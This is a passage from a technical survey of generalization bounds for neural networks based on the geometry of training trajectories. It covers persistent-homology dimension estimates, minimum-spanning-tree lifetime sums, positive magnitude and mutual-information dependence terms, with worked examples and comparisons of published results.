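A training run does not meet the assumptions of the scaling law, because successive iterates are not independent draws. Birdal and colleagues instead use an inequality that holds for every finite subset of a bounded set of dimension d: for any D above d, E_1 is at most a constant times m^(1−1/D). The slope is therefore asymptotically at most 1 − 1/d, so the estimate is at most d. This makes it a lower bound on the dimension, although they describe it as an upper bound.

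### Calibration on simple shapes

The tree on m random points in a segment of length 1 runs from the leftmost point to the rightmost. Its length E_1 averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.980 for 100 points and 0.998 for 1,000. The slope of log E_1 against log m is about 0.008, so the estimated dimension is 1.01.

In a unit square, E_1 grows like √m, as it did for the square grid in the last section, so the slope is 1/2 and the estimate is 2.

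In a cube, neighboring points lie about m^(−1/3) apart, so the slope should be 2/3. *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) reports a measured slope of about 0.65, which gives a dimension of 2.86 instead of 3. The formula magnifies a small error in the slope by a factor of about d². For example, raising the slope from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the estimated dimension from 10 to 11.1.

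### Calibration on moving weights

Iterates also have an order in time. A simple example is a random walk of T unit steps in random directions, in a space with very many dimensions. Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem two iterates g steps apart are at a distance of about √g. The iterates closest in time are therefore also the closest in space, and the tree joins each sampled iterate to the next one. In a subsample of m iterates, neighbors are about T/m steps apart, so the edges have length about √(T/m) and E_1 is about √(mT). With T = 5,000, this is 707 for m = 100 and 2,236 for m = 1,000. The slope of log E_1 against log m is 1/2, so the estimated dimension is 2, which is also the dimension of a Brownian path.

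The same calculation works for other kinds of motion. If the distance grows like g^h and the tree connects the points in time order, E_1 is about m(T/m)^h, so the slope is 1 − h and the estimated dimension is 1/h.

| Motion of the weights | Distance after g steps | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift in one direction | proportional to g | 0 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, tail index β between 1 and 2 | about g^(1/β) | 1 − 1/β | β |
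| Random walk | about √g | 1/2 | 2 |
| Noise around a fixed point | constant for large g | near 1 | very large |

The estimate describes how displacement grows with time. It is close to 1 for a run that drifts, close to 2 for one that diffuses freely, and above 2 for one that hovers around a point.

### Mixtures of drift and noise

Real runs combine these motions, and the estimated dimension depends on the gaps between sampled iterates. If the random walk also drifts by 0.3 per step in a fixed direction, the squared distance after g steps is g + 0.09g². Evenly spaced subsamples of 1,000 and 5,000 iterates then give E_1 values of about 2,693 and 5,220, and an estimated dimension of 1.7.

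With a drift of 0.03 per step, the estimate is 2.0, the same as with no drift. Over the whole run, the drift moves the weights a distance of 150, while the noise moves them only about 71. But the sampled iterates are only one to five steps apart, and over those gaps the noise is much larger than the drift, so it determines the estimate.

Near a minimum, the gradient pulls the weights back. If the squared distance between iterates g steps apart levels off like 1 − e^(−g/50), so that the pull takes effect over about 50 steps, subsamples of 50 and 1,000 out of 5,000 iterates give an estimated dimension of 2.7. Birdal and colleagues measured values above 2. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the estimate rose from 3.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 to 4.2 at 0.01. A pull towards a minimum would produce this increase, since a larger learning rate brings the weights back in fewer steps,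 but their data do not rule out other causes.

Large jumps lower the estimate. Birdal and colleagues plotted the distances among the last 200 iterates and saw clearer clusters in runs with lower estimates. They attribute the clusters to heavy-tailed noise, which makes the weights wander, jump, and wander again. A jump adds about the same length to E_1 in every subsample that has points on both sides of it, which flattens the fitted line. If the random walk above also makes a few jumps with a total length of 5,000, E_1 is about 7,236 for 1,000 iterates and 10,000 for all 5,000 iterates, and the estimate falls from 2 to about 1.25. You cannot tell from a low estimate alone whether a run drifted or jumped.

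The estimate also ignores scale. Multiplying every distance by c adds ln c to every value of ln E_1, which leaves the slope unchanged. A run therefore gets the same estimate as one that traces the same pattern a thousand times larger, although the covering number distinguishes them. The bounds in the next section use E_1, which depends on scale.

### Accuracy on known fractals

In *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology*, Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019) tested the method on fractals of known dimension. They sampled a million independent points from each fractal and averaged the estimates over ten trials. For comparison, they also estimated the box-counting dimension and the correlation dimension, which is computed from the number of pairs of points within distance r of each other.

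| Set | True dimension | From E_1 | From E_0.5 | Correlation | Box counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.586 |
| Cantor set times an interval | 1.631 | 1.623 | 1.629 | 1.633 | 1.618 |
| Cantor set times itself | 1.262 | 1.289 | 1.263 | 1.263 | 1.267 |
| Menger sponge (a cube with holes at every scale) | 2.727 | 2.706 | 2.705 | 2.716 | 2.703 |

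The spanning-tree estimate was about as accurate as the correlation dimension and easier to use than box counting, because one rule for choosing the fitting range worked on every example. Its largest error with α = 1, about 2%, occurred on the Cantor set times itself, which consists of infinitely many separate points. Lower values of α reduced this error but made the estimates vary more between samples. Estimates from loops and voids were mostly worse. The review *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) draws the same conclusion from this comparison.

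The methods disagreed on chaotic attractors, the sets that some deterministic systems settle into. For the Rulkov attractor, the estimates were 1.01 from the correlation dimension, 1.52 from box counting, and 1.62 (α = 0.5) and 1.87 (α = 1) from the spanning tree. Jaquette and Schweinhart could not tell whether the methods were estimating different dimensions or converging slowly to the same one. They also found that neither the error of the line fit nor the spread between trials indicated how far an estimate was from the true dimension. Close agreement between random seeds is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

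All these tests used 200 times as many points as a typical trajectory study. The points on the fractals of known dimension were also independent, whereas those on the attractors were successive states of one system. Birdal and colleagues ran a test closer to training, simulating heavy-tailed processes in 128 dimensions with 100 to 1,500 points and tail indices between 1 and 2. They compared the estimated dimensions with the tail indices. The estimates were slightly too high but improved with more points.

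The subsampling can cause part of this excess. In a random subsample of 1,000 of the 5,000 iterates, the gaps vary in length, and E_1 for the random walk is about 2,050 instead of the 2,236 for even gaps. The full run has only one-step gaps and an E_1 of 4,999. The slope between these two sample sizes is 0.55, which gives a dimension of 2.2 instead of 2. Using only subsamples that are a small fraction of the run reduces this error.

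Replacing least squares with line fits that resist outliers made almost no difference in Birdal and colleagues' tests. The choice of α mattered more. As they raised α from 0.5 to 2.5, the estimate first fell and then rose, and the best α depends on the unknown dimension. They kept α = 1 and assumed that the dimension is above 1. With this choice, the method cannot detect a smaller dimension. For the Cantor set, whose dimension is 0.63, E_1 approaches 1 as the sample grows, so the method estimates a dimension of 1.

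### How many iterates

Birdal and colleagues used 1,000 iterates for the image network AlexNet and only 200 for their other networks. Dupuis and colleagues used 5,000. They found a weaker relationship between the dimension and the generalization gap at the highest learning rates and smallest batch sizes, and suspected that these noisier runs need more points.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the estimate depends on when the recording starts. They continued training for 15,000 steps after convergence and estimated the dimension separately on each block of 5,000. With Euclidean distance, the estimates changed by less than 1% on average. With loss-based distance, the average change between the first and last blocks was about 7% for a five-layer network on housing data and under 3% in the other two settings.

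A change of 1% can still reorder networks whose estimates lie close together. Tan and colleagues therefore also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings coincide, between the estimates from the first and last blocks:

| Network and data | Euclidean distance | Loss-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, housing data | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.65 |
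| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Their conclusion that the ordering is consistent across blocks is fair for AlexNet with Euclidean distance, but 0.14 is close to no agreement, and 0.45 is only moderate agreement.

### Cost and shortcuts

Finding a spanning tree on 5,000 points takes little compute once the distances are known. Computing the distances is harder, and for Euclidean distance the difficulty is memory. At 32 bits per weight, 5,000 copies of a network with 278,800 weights take 5.6 gigabytes, and 5,000 copies of one with 10 million weights take 200 gigabytes.

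For their transformers, Andreeva and colleagues used a random projection. They multiplied each weight vector by a fixed random matrix and stored the much shorter result. The length needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of iterates and does not depend on the number of weights. They chose a length so that, with high probability, no distance between iterates changed by more than 5%.

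Stretching all distances equally would not affect the dimension, but uneven errors could. In the worst case, E_1 is 5% too low for the smallest subsample and 5% too high for the largest, or the reverse. Between 1,000 and 5,000 points, this shifts the slope by 0.06, so an estimate of 2 could become as low as 1.8 or as high as 2.3. Andreeva and colleagues suspected that the projections contributed to the weaker results of their Euclidean measures on transformers.

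Computing the loss-based distance requires the loss of every iterate on every training example. With 5,000 iterates and 50,000 examples, that is 250 million network evaluations, or 5,000 passes through the data. Tan and colleagues spent most of their computing time on this version of the dimension.

Computing the distance on a random part of the training set takes proportionally less computation. Dupuis and colleagues tried fractions from 2% to 99% on MNIST and on housing data, and found almost the same dimension with 40% of the examples as with all of them. Andreeva and colleagues mostly used 10% for their larger networks, after checking on a vision transformer that the lifetime sum and magnitude (defined in the next section) were also stable.

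### Adding the dimension to the training loss

Birdal and colleagues also used the estimate as a regularizer, a penalty that training tries to keep small. At each step, training minimizes

loss + λ · estimated dimension,

where the dimension comes from a sliding window of recent iterates, for example the latest 50, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This works because software can differentiate the estimate with respect to the current weights. The earlier iterates are fixed, so only tree edges that end at the current weights contribute to the gradient. Each of these edges lengthens fastest when the current weights move directly away from its other end. The slope of the fitted line is a weighted sum of the ln E_1 values, with negative coefficients for small subsamples and positive ones for large subsamples. The penalty therefore pulls the current weights towards their neighbors in the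 large subsamples and pushes them away from their neighbors in the small ones. The estimate does not depend on scale, so its gradient is ten times larger when all distances are ten times smaller, and the same λ has a stronger effect when training moves in small steps.

They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and λ = 1, and repeated the experiment ten times. The penalty lowered the estimated dimension at every learning rate:

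| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 3.21 | 3.35 | 3.54 | 3.67 | 4.2 |
| With penalty | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.75 |

Test accuracy was higher with the penalty, most clearly where the unregularized network did poorly. The difference was statistically significant at every learning rate except 0.01. Birdal and colleagues show the accuracies only in a plot. In describing the experiment, they give the learning rates as 0.01 to 0.1, which does not match the table. They present the experiment as a proof of concept on a simple network.

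The experiment does not show that a smaller dimension caused the improvement. The only comparison was with training without a penalty, so a simpler penalty on the weights or on the size of the steps might have helped as much. Each epoch has 391 steps, so a window of 50 iterates covers only about an eighth of an epoch. The penalty therefore controls the short-term shape of the path throughout training, whereas the earlier experiments used trajectories of steps taken after convergence.

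## Bounds for a finite trajectory: lifetime sums and positive magnitude

A recorded training run is finite, so it has dimension 0, but its lifetime sums are positive. Andreeva and colleagues therefore replaced the dimension in the bound with finite quantities that researchers use to estimate it. One of their two 2024 theorems uses the lifetime sum E_α, and the other uses positive magnitude, an effective number of distinct points in the trajectory.

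### The lifetime-sum bound

The first theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B. It allows any distance between weight vectors, as long as the average difference between two models' losses on the training examples is at most L times their distance. Euclidean distance meets this condition if the loss has Lipschitz constant L, and the loss-based distance meets it with L = 1. For every α from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

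worst-case gap ≤ 2B √( 2 ln(1 + K·E_α) / n ) + 2B/√n + 3B √( (I + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where K = 2(2L√n/B)^α. The three terms are the complexity term, the rounding cost and the dependence term. I is the total mutual information, which measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the particular training data. The next section explains it.

The theorem holds for every n, whereas the fractal bounds hold only for n above some unknown threshold. The theorem does not require Ahlfors regularity. Recording of the trajectory may start and stop at times that depend on the data, for example when the training accuracy reaches 100%. The order of the steps does not matter, because the theorem treats the trajectory as a set.

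The theorem also covers classification error, which the fractal bounds could not usefully do. With the 0–1 loss, the loss-based distance between two networks is the share of training examples that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The theorem still does not cover cross-entropy.

The theorem makes few assumptions about the model, so it also applies to other kinds of learning. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, applied it to networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. They split such a network's error into its training loss, a generalization gap, and a term that depends on the data and the noise process. They bounded the gap using the lifetime sum of the training trajectory.

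### From a spanning tree to a covering number

The proof starts from a covering bound of the kind used for the fractal dimension. If N_r is the trajectory's covering number at radius r, the Rademacher complexity is at most

Lr + B √( 2 ln N_r / n ).

The remaining step is to show that a trajectory with a small lifetime sum needs few balls.

We pick any iterate as the first centre, then keep adding iterates that lie more than r from every centre chosen so far, until no such iterate remains. Every iterate is then within r of some centre, so the number M of centres is at least N_r.

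Next, take a minimum spanning tree on the whole trajectory and walk around it, using every edge twice and returning to the start. The walk has length 2E_1 and passes through all M centres. If M is at least 2, each stretch from one centre to the next is longer than r, so M·r < 2E_1, which gives M < 2E_1/r.

For α below 1, each stretch consists of edges whose lengths add up to more than r. The power of a sum is at most the sum of the powers when α ≤ 1, so the α-th powers of those edges add up to more than r^α. Therefore M < 2E_α/r^α. Allowing for the case of a single centre,

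N_r ≤ 1 + 2E_α / r^α.

For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 with r = 1, this procedure picks the centres 0, 3 and 7. With α = 1, the inequality gives 1 + 2·7 = 15, which is 5 times the actual number of balls. The bound on the gap contains only the logarithm of this number, which is 2.7 instead of 1.1.

The argument fails for α above 1. For 101 evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1, E_2 is 100 · 0.01² = 0.01, but for the two endpoints alone it is 1. Adding points between the centres can therefore make E_2 arbitrarily small.

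The factor 2 is needed even for α ≤ 1. The corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1 have E_1 = 2, and adding the triangle's center lowers E_1 to about 1.73. Andreeva and colleagues describe E_α as increasing when a set grows. This example contradicts that, but their proof uses only the version with the factor 2.

Setting r = B/(L√n) makes the rounding error 2Lr equal to 2B/√n, and the number of balls is then at most 1 + 2(L√n/B)^α · E_α. The published theorem has 2L in place of L because its proof counts disjoint balls of radius r/2 = B/(2L√n), whose centres are guaranteed only to be at least r/2 apart. This adds at most ln 2 to the logarithm. The radius does not depend on α, so the bound holds for all α at once, and a user may look at the trajectory before choosing the α that gives the smallest bound.

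### Magnitude

Magnitude measures how many distinct points a set appears to have at a given scale. Andreeva, Limbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks*, trace it to a measure of biodiversity that Solow and Polasky proposed in 1994 and Leinster turned into a mathematical theory in 2013. By this measure, an ecosystem with ten nearly identical species has an effective number of species close to 1.

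The definition gives each point a a coefficient c(a). The literature calls these coefficients weights, but they have nothing to do with a network's weights. At scale s, the coefficients solve one equation for each point a:

sum over all points b of e^(−s · distance(a, b)) · c(b) = 1.

The magnitude is the sum of the coefficients. For a single point, the equation is c = 1, so the magnitude is 1. For two points at distance d, both coefficients are equal by symmetry, and the equation is c + e^(−sd)·c = 1. The magnitude is therefore

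2 / (1 + e^(−sd)).

It is close to 1 when sd is small, 1.46 when sd = 1 and 1.99 when sd = 5. Two points thus count as one when they are much closer than 1/s, and as two when they are much farther apart.

For points on a line, solving the system gives a magnitude of 1 plus the sum of tanh(s · gap/2) over the gaps between neighbors. For 0, 1, 3 and 7, the magnitude is 1.35 at s = 0.1, 3.19 at s = 1 and almost exactly 4 at s = 10. At s = 1, the points' coefficients are 0.73, 0.61, 0.86 and 0.98, respectively. The coefficient of 7 is close to 1 because the point is isolated, while those of 0 and 1 are smaller because the two points are close together.

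For points on a line, the gaps are the edges of the minimum spanning tree, so magnitude is related to the lifetime sum. For small s, tanh(s · gap/2) is close to s · gap/2, so the magnitude is about 1 + s·E_1/2, where E_1 is the total length. For large s, each edge adds nearly 1 to the magnitude and exactly 1 to E_0, so the magnitude approaches the number of points. In higher dimensions, magnitude depends on all the pairwise distances, so this relation is only a guide.

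Magnitude is used in topological data analysis, but it is a geometric quantity, and Andreeva (2025) contrasts it with persistent homology on these grounds in *Metric magnitude and topological methods for machine learning and biomedical data analysis*. Magnitude stays the same only under changes that preserve distances. Computing it usually requires inverting a matrix with one row per point, which she describes as an obstacle for large data sets. For trajectories of 5,000 steps, Andreeva and her co-authors instead solved the corresponding linear equations approximately with an iterative method.

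The 2023 paper was the first to connect magnitude with generalization. It used the magnitude dimension, the rate at which ln(magnitude) grows relative to ln s as s goes to infinity. For compact sets in Euclidean space, this equals the persistent homology dimension when the limit exists, so the paper substituted it into the bound of Birdal and colleagues. But every finite run again has dimension 0. For example, the magnitude of 5,000 iterates levels off at 5,000 as s grows, so ln 5,000 / ln s tends to 0.

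The paper also proposed magnitude at a fixed scale as an effective number of models. It argued informally that if the growth rate of magnitude is related to generalization, its value at a fixed scale should be too. The paper's plots of dimension against test accuracy showed a correlation, stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but no theorem yet linked magnitude at a fixed scale to the generalization gap.

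### Why only the positive coefficients count

Some coefficients can be negative. For the corners and midpoint of a square with side 1, at s = 0.5, each corner has coefficient 0.406 and the midpoint has −0.140. The corners already represent the middle of the square, and the negative coefficient corrects for the overlap. The magnitude, which is the sum of all the coefficients, is 1.48. Positive magnitude, written PMag, sums only the positive coefficients, which gives 1.62.

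Andreeva and colleagues introduced this version because they needed it to bound the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory. Let S(v) be the average of σ_i · loss(v, z_i) over the n examples, which measures how well the losses of model v match the random signs σ_i, and let w be the model with the largest S(v).

1. At scale Ls, the equation for w says that the sum over v of c(v) · e^(−sL · distance(w, v)) is 1. Leaving out the negative coefficients can only raise the sum, so the positive coefficients alone give at least 1.
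2. The difference S(w) − S(v) is at most the average difference between the two models' losses, which is at most L times their distance. Hence e^(−sL · distance(w, v)) is at most e^(s(S(v) − S(w))).
3. Replace each exponential by this larger one. The sum stays at least 1, because no remaining coefficient is negative. A negative coefficient would have turned the increase into a decrease, and the argument would stop here.
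4. Multiply both sides by e^(sS(w)). This gives e^(sS(w)) ≤ sum over v of c(v) · e^(sS(v)), taken over the positive coefficients.
5. Average over the random signs. For each fixed v, the average of e^(sS(v)) is at most e^(s²B²/(2n)). The average of e^(sS(w)) is therefore at most PMag · e^(s²B²/(2n)).

Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

Rad ≤ (1/s) ln PMag(Ls) + sB²/(2n),

where PMag(Ls) is the positive magnitude of the trajectory at scale Ls. The second theorem of 2024 follows directly. For any s > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

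worst-case gap ≤ (2/s) ln PMag(Ls) + sB²/n + 3B √( (I + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This theorem has the same dependence term as the lifetime-sum bound. It makes one more assumption, which guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution at every scale. Euclidean distance and the loss-based distance both satisfy this assumption.

If every coefficient equals 1, PMag is the number N of models, and the best choice of s gives Rad ≤ B√(2 ln N / n), the standard bound for N models. Positive magnitude thus replaces the number of models in a standard argument.

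With the loss-based distance, two iterates can have distance 0, and the definition must merge them before the coefficients are computed. Otherwise, two such iterates would both give the equation c₁ + c₂ = 1, which has ½ and ½ as a solution but also 3 and −2. The magnitude is 1 for both solutions, but the sum of the positive coefficients is 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

The theorem does not cover ordinary magnitude, which is never larger than positive magnitude. The two are equal when s is large enough to make every coefficient positive. In one experiment with vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), the relation between the two magnitudes was nearly monotonic.

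### The choice of scale

Only the Rademacher step involves s, and it holds for every s on the same data, so a user may try many scales and keep the smallest bound. The best scale depends on how spread out the trajectory is. The table illustrates this for a trajectory of two models at loss-based distance d, with B = 1 and n = 50,000. It gives the sum of the two terms that contain s, at the two scales that Andreeva and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

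| Distance d | s = 0.01 | s = √n ≈ 223.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

At a small scale, the two models count as almost one point, and the bound increases with the distance between them. At a large scale, they count as two points, and the bound increases with the number of points. A small scale suits iterates that are extremely close together.

Andreeva and colleagues chose s = √n so that the term sB²/n shrinks like 1/√n. They also tried s = 0.01, and argued that the bound need not diverge for small s because PMag tends to 1 as s goes to 0. For the square and its midpoint, ordinary magnitude tends to 1, but PMag tends to about 1.26. The term (2/s) ln PMag is then about 46 at s = 0.01, so the bound is vacuous. They list the behavior of PMag at small scales as an open problem.

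Small scales can also fail as predictors. For graph networks (which process data made of nodes and links), magnitude at s = 0.01 was close to 1 for nearly every run, so it was of little use for ranking them. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the correlation between magnitude and the generalization gap was very stable across large values of s and varied more across small ones.

When distances are Euclidean, a large scale has the opposite problem. The smaller transformer has about 2.7 million weights. A step that changes each weight by 0.0001 has length 0.16, and e^(−223.6 · 0.16) is about 10^(−16). If all iterates were at least this far apart, every coefficient would be 1 to many decimal places, and PMag would equal the number of iterates regardless of the path's shape.

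The theorem sets the scale at Ls, but the Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute for a large network, so the experiments used fixed scales instead. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the bound that replaces mutual information with a stability condition and suggests a scale of order n^(1/3), or about 37 for n = 50,000.

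### Counting the iterates

Andreeva and colleagues did not evaluate their bounds numerically, because they aimed to show a correlation with the generalization gap. The figures below come from substituting n = 50,000, B = 1 and a trajectory of 5,000 distinct iterates into the two theorems, not from their paper.

At α = 0, every edge of the tree adds 1 to the lifetime sum, whatever its length. Then E_0 = 4,999 and K = 2, and the complexity term is

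2 √( 2 ln(9,999) / 50,000 ) ≈ 0.038.

This value is the same for every run of 5,000 distinct iterates. Covering the trajectory directly, without a tree, gives a slightly smaller bound. Since the trajectory has 5,000 points, 5,000 balls of radius 0 cover it, and the bound is 2√(2 ln(5,000)/50,000) ≈ 0.037 with no rounding term. The positive-magnitude bound is also 0.037 if PMag is 5,000 and s is about 923.

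Geometry can therefore lower the bound by at most 3.7 percentage points compared with counting the iterates. Any part of the gap beyond that must come from the other terms. If a training setup produces a worst-case gap above 0.10 in more than 5% of runs, the dependence term must be at least 0.063, which requires a total mutual information I of at least 41. Nobody can compute I for such a network, so the term that accounts for most of the gap has no known value.

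Longer runs barely change this. Counting a million iterates gives 0.047.

The lifetime sum at α = 1 does depend on geometry, but the logarithm flattens its effect. With the loss-based distance, L = 1 and K ≈ 894:

| E_1 | Average edge length | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.047 |

A tree that is 10,000 times longer raises the term by only 2 percentage points. With the 0.009 added by rounding, the lifetime-sum bound falls below the counting bound only when E_1 is less than about 0.15. At that value, for the 0–1 loss, joined iterates differ on an average of about 1.5 of the 50,000 training examples.

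Positive magnitude (PMag) also has to be small for its bound to improve on the one from counting iterates. At s = √n, this requires the 5,000 iterates to amount to fewer than about 38 effective points. If PMag were close to 5,000 at that scale, the terms with s would add up to 0.081, more than twice the value from counting.

The bound is least informative in its most favorable case, when every recorded iterate classifies all training examples correctly. Under the 0–1 loss, all distances are then 0, so E_1 = 0 and the complexity term vanishes. A network that fits the training data this way but has a test error of 9% still has a gap of 0.09. If such gaps are typical for the training setup, I must be at least about 70, and the dependence term has to account for almost the entire gap.

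Even where geometry helps, the lifetime sum does not give the tightest bound. The proof chooses centres greedily, which requires the same table of distances as the tree. The number of centres, M, is at least N_r and at most 1 + 2E_α/r^α, so using M directly always gives a bound at least as small as the lifetime sum does. Leroux and colleagues argue for lifetime sums and magnitude because they reflect how points are arranged inside each ball, while covering numbers do not. Clustered iterates contribute short edges to the tree and share their coefficients in the magnitude. This sensitivity may help to rank networks, but it cannot tighten the bound.

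Tuci and colleagues were the first to estimate a bound of this kind in full. To avoid computing Lipschitz constants, they replaced any topological quantity with √(2 ln T), which depends only on the number of iterations T. Their estimates for a vision transformer and a graph network ranged from 48% to 105%, while the measured worst-case gaps ranged from 4.6% to 12.8%. Six of the eight estimates were below 100%. Since T was the same throughout, the differences between the estimates reflect the estimated stability of training.

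### Sensitivity to step size

Unlike estimated dimensions, lifetime sums are predictors that depend on scale. Doubling all distances doubles E_1 but leaves the estimated dimension unchanged. For example, shortening the steps of the previous section's random walk from 1 to 0.01 lowers E_1 from 4,999 to about 50, while the estimated dimension stays at about 2.

The step length enters E_1 directly. Joining the iterates in the order in which the optimizer visited them gives a spanning tree, and the minimum spanning tree cannot be longer. Therefore

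E_1 ≤ total length of all recorded steps.

For plain SGD, raising the learning rate tenfold makes this limit ten times larger if the gradients stay about the same size. For a random walk in many dimensions, E_1 nearly equals the walk's total length.

This limit is much easier to compute than E_1, because it needs 4,999 distances, while the tree needs 12.5 million. The theorem remains true with the total length in place of E_1. Andreeva and colleagues did not compare the two quantities, so their experiments can't show how much E_1 improves on the path length.

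The response of the lifetime sum E_1 to step size has a small effect on the bound but a large effect on rankings. Doubling E_1 from 10 to 20 raises the complexity term only from 0.038 to 0.040, but a rank correlation ignores the size of a difference, so the network with the larger sum still ranks higher.

With Euclidean distance, ranking runs by E_1 also ignores the Lipschitz constant L. At α = 1, the complexity term depends on the product L·E_1. Suppose two runs differ only in the units of the weights, so that one has distances ten times larger and a Lipschitz constant ten times smaller. The product, and therefore the bound, is the same for both runs, but E_1 differs by a factor of ten. Ranking by E_1 alone is justified if L is about the same across runs. The loss-based distance removes the problem because L is always 1. Under that distance, E_1 depends on how much each step changes the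 losses on the training examples, so a long step in a flat direction adds little.

Comparisons also require the same number of recorded iterates. Tuci and colleagues sampled 1,500 of 5,000 iterates to save computation. If the samples are evenly spaced, this lowers E_1 for a random walk from 4,999 to about 2,740. The estimated dimension corrects for sample size by design.

Positive magnitude lies between the two. Doubling all distances has the same effect on it as doubling the scale s, so its response to step size depends on s. When the steps are short compared with 1/s, longer steps raise PMag. Once every iterate counts as a separate point, PMag equals the number of iterates, and longer steps don't change it.

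## How the bounds handle a trajectory that depends on the data

The bounds on lifetime sums and positive magnitude include a term of unknown value for how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data. Researchers have tried either measuring this dependence with a quantity from information theory or assuming that training is stable, so that replacing a few training examples changes the trajectory's losses only slightly.

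### Why the union bound fails

Suppose a training procedure stores the training set and produces a model that returns the stored label for any training image and answers "cat" for every other image. With ten equally common classes and no repeated images, its training error is 0 and its population error is 90%, a gap of 90 percentage points. Setting N = 1 in the union bound because each training set produces exactly one model would wrongly cap this gap at about 0.5 percentage points for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

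The mistake is applying Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model fixed before the data are drawn. The lookup model stores the training examples, so its loss on each is 0 whatever its population error is. A valid union bound would have to cover every model that any training set could have produced.

The bound based on Rademacher complexity fails for a related reason. Its proof uses a step called symmetrization, which draws a second sample of n examples and tosses a coin for each position to decide whether to swap the training example with the new one. For a fixed set of models, the swaps change nothing on average, because both examples come from the same distribution. If the set depends on the training data, swapping examples also changes the set. A single model, such as the lookup model, has Rademacher complexity 0, so the formula would wrongly give a bound of 1.6 points.

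Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, considered taking the union over fewer training sets by drawing a pool of, say, 2n examples and including only models trained on sets of n examples from it. But the pool contains nearly 4^n such sets. If each one produces its own models, ln N is about 1.39n and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Foster and colleagues point out that this approach ignores how similar the models from similar training sets may be.

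### Total mutual information

Total mutual information compares two situations. In the real one, the trajectory comes from training on the data at hand. In the artificial one, it comes from a separate run on an independent training set. Total mutual information is the smallest number I such that, for every event A concerning the data and the trajectory,

probability of A in the real situation ≤ e^I · probability of A in the artificial situation.

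This is enough to extend the Rademacher bound to trajectories that depend on the data. In the artificial situation, where the trajectory does not depend on the data, the usual bound of 2 Rad + 3B √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) fails with probability at most δ′. In the real situation, it fails with probability at most e^I · δ′. Choosing δ′ = δ·e^(−I) makes this limit δ and turns ln(1/δ′) into I + ln(1/δ). The second term of the bound becomes 3B √((I + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which is the dependence term in the theorems of Andreeva and colleagues.

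A weak dependence on the data loosens the bound only slightly. Suppose training can produce only two trajectories, one when the training set has more cats than dogs and one when it doesn't, and each case occurs half the time. Then I = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For n = 50,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, this raises the dependence term from 0.0164 to 0.0182. The term stays below 1 as long as I is less than about 11,000, or 0.22 per training example.

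Earlier fractal bounds used related quantities. The constant M of Şimşekli and colleagues plays the same role as e^I, but only for events about the balls that the trajectory touches. According to a comparison in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024), Hodgkinson and colleagues (2022) used the total mutual information between the data and the whole trajectory. Their bound assumes a bounded, Lipschitz loss and uses a fractal dimension based on Euclidean distance.

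### When the information term is infinite

Total mutual information can be infinite even for an algorithm that generalizes well. Suppose each example z is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the model has a single weight w with loss (w − z)²/2. Gradient descent on the whole training set, starting at 0 with a learning rate of 1, reaches the average of the training examples in one step. Let A be the event that the first step lands exactly on this average. A always happens in the real situation but has probability 0 in the artificial one, because two independent training sets almost never have exactly the same average. No finite I satisfies the definition, so the bound is infinite, even though the expected gap of the final weight is only 1/(12n), or less than two millionths for n = 50,000.

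Choosing batches at random does not help. The first SGD step lands on the average of some batch from the training set. A training set has finitely many batches, so the probability that an independent run lands exactly on one of their averages is still 0.

Computers store data and weights with finite precision, so I is finite but not necessarily small. If the trajectory identifies the training set, I is at least n times the entropy of one example. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so its labels alone have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per example. The dependence term is then at least 3√(2.3/2) ≈ 3.2 for every n, which makes the bound vacuous.

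Nobody has computed the term I for a real network. It depends on the probabilities of all possible training sets and trajectories, and estimating it would require far more training runs than is feasible. Leroux and colleagues conclude that no usable bound on the term is known for SGD or Adam, the optimizers people use in practice.

### Priors over trajectories

Total mutual information must cover every event, so a dependence that appears in very few runs can make it large. In 2024, Dupuis and colleagues reduced this problem by extending PAC-Bayesian theory from single weight vectors to sets of them, such as whole trajectories. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the gap of algorithms with random outputs. In its usual form, the user chooses a probability distribution over weight vectors, called the prior, before seeing the data. The penalty depends on how much more probable the algorithm's output is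 after training than under the prior.

Let p be the probability of the observed trajectory given the training data, divided by its probability under the prior. For continuous weights, p is a ratio of densities. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B. For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the algorithm's random choices,

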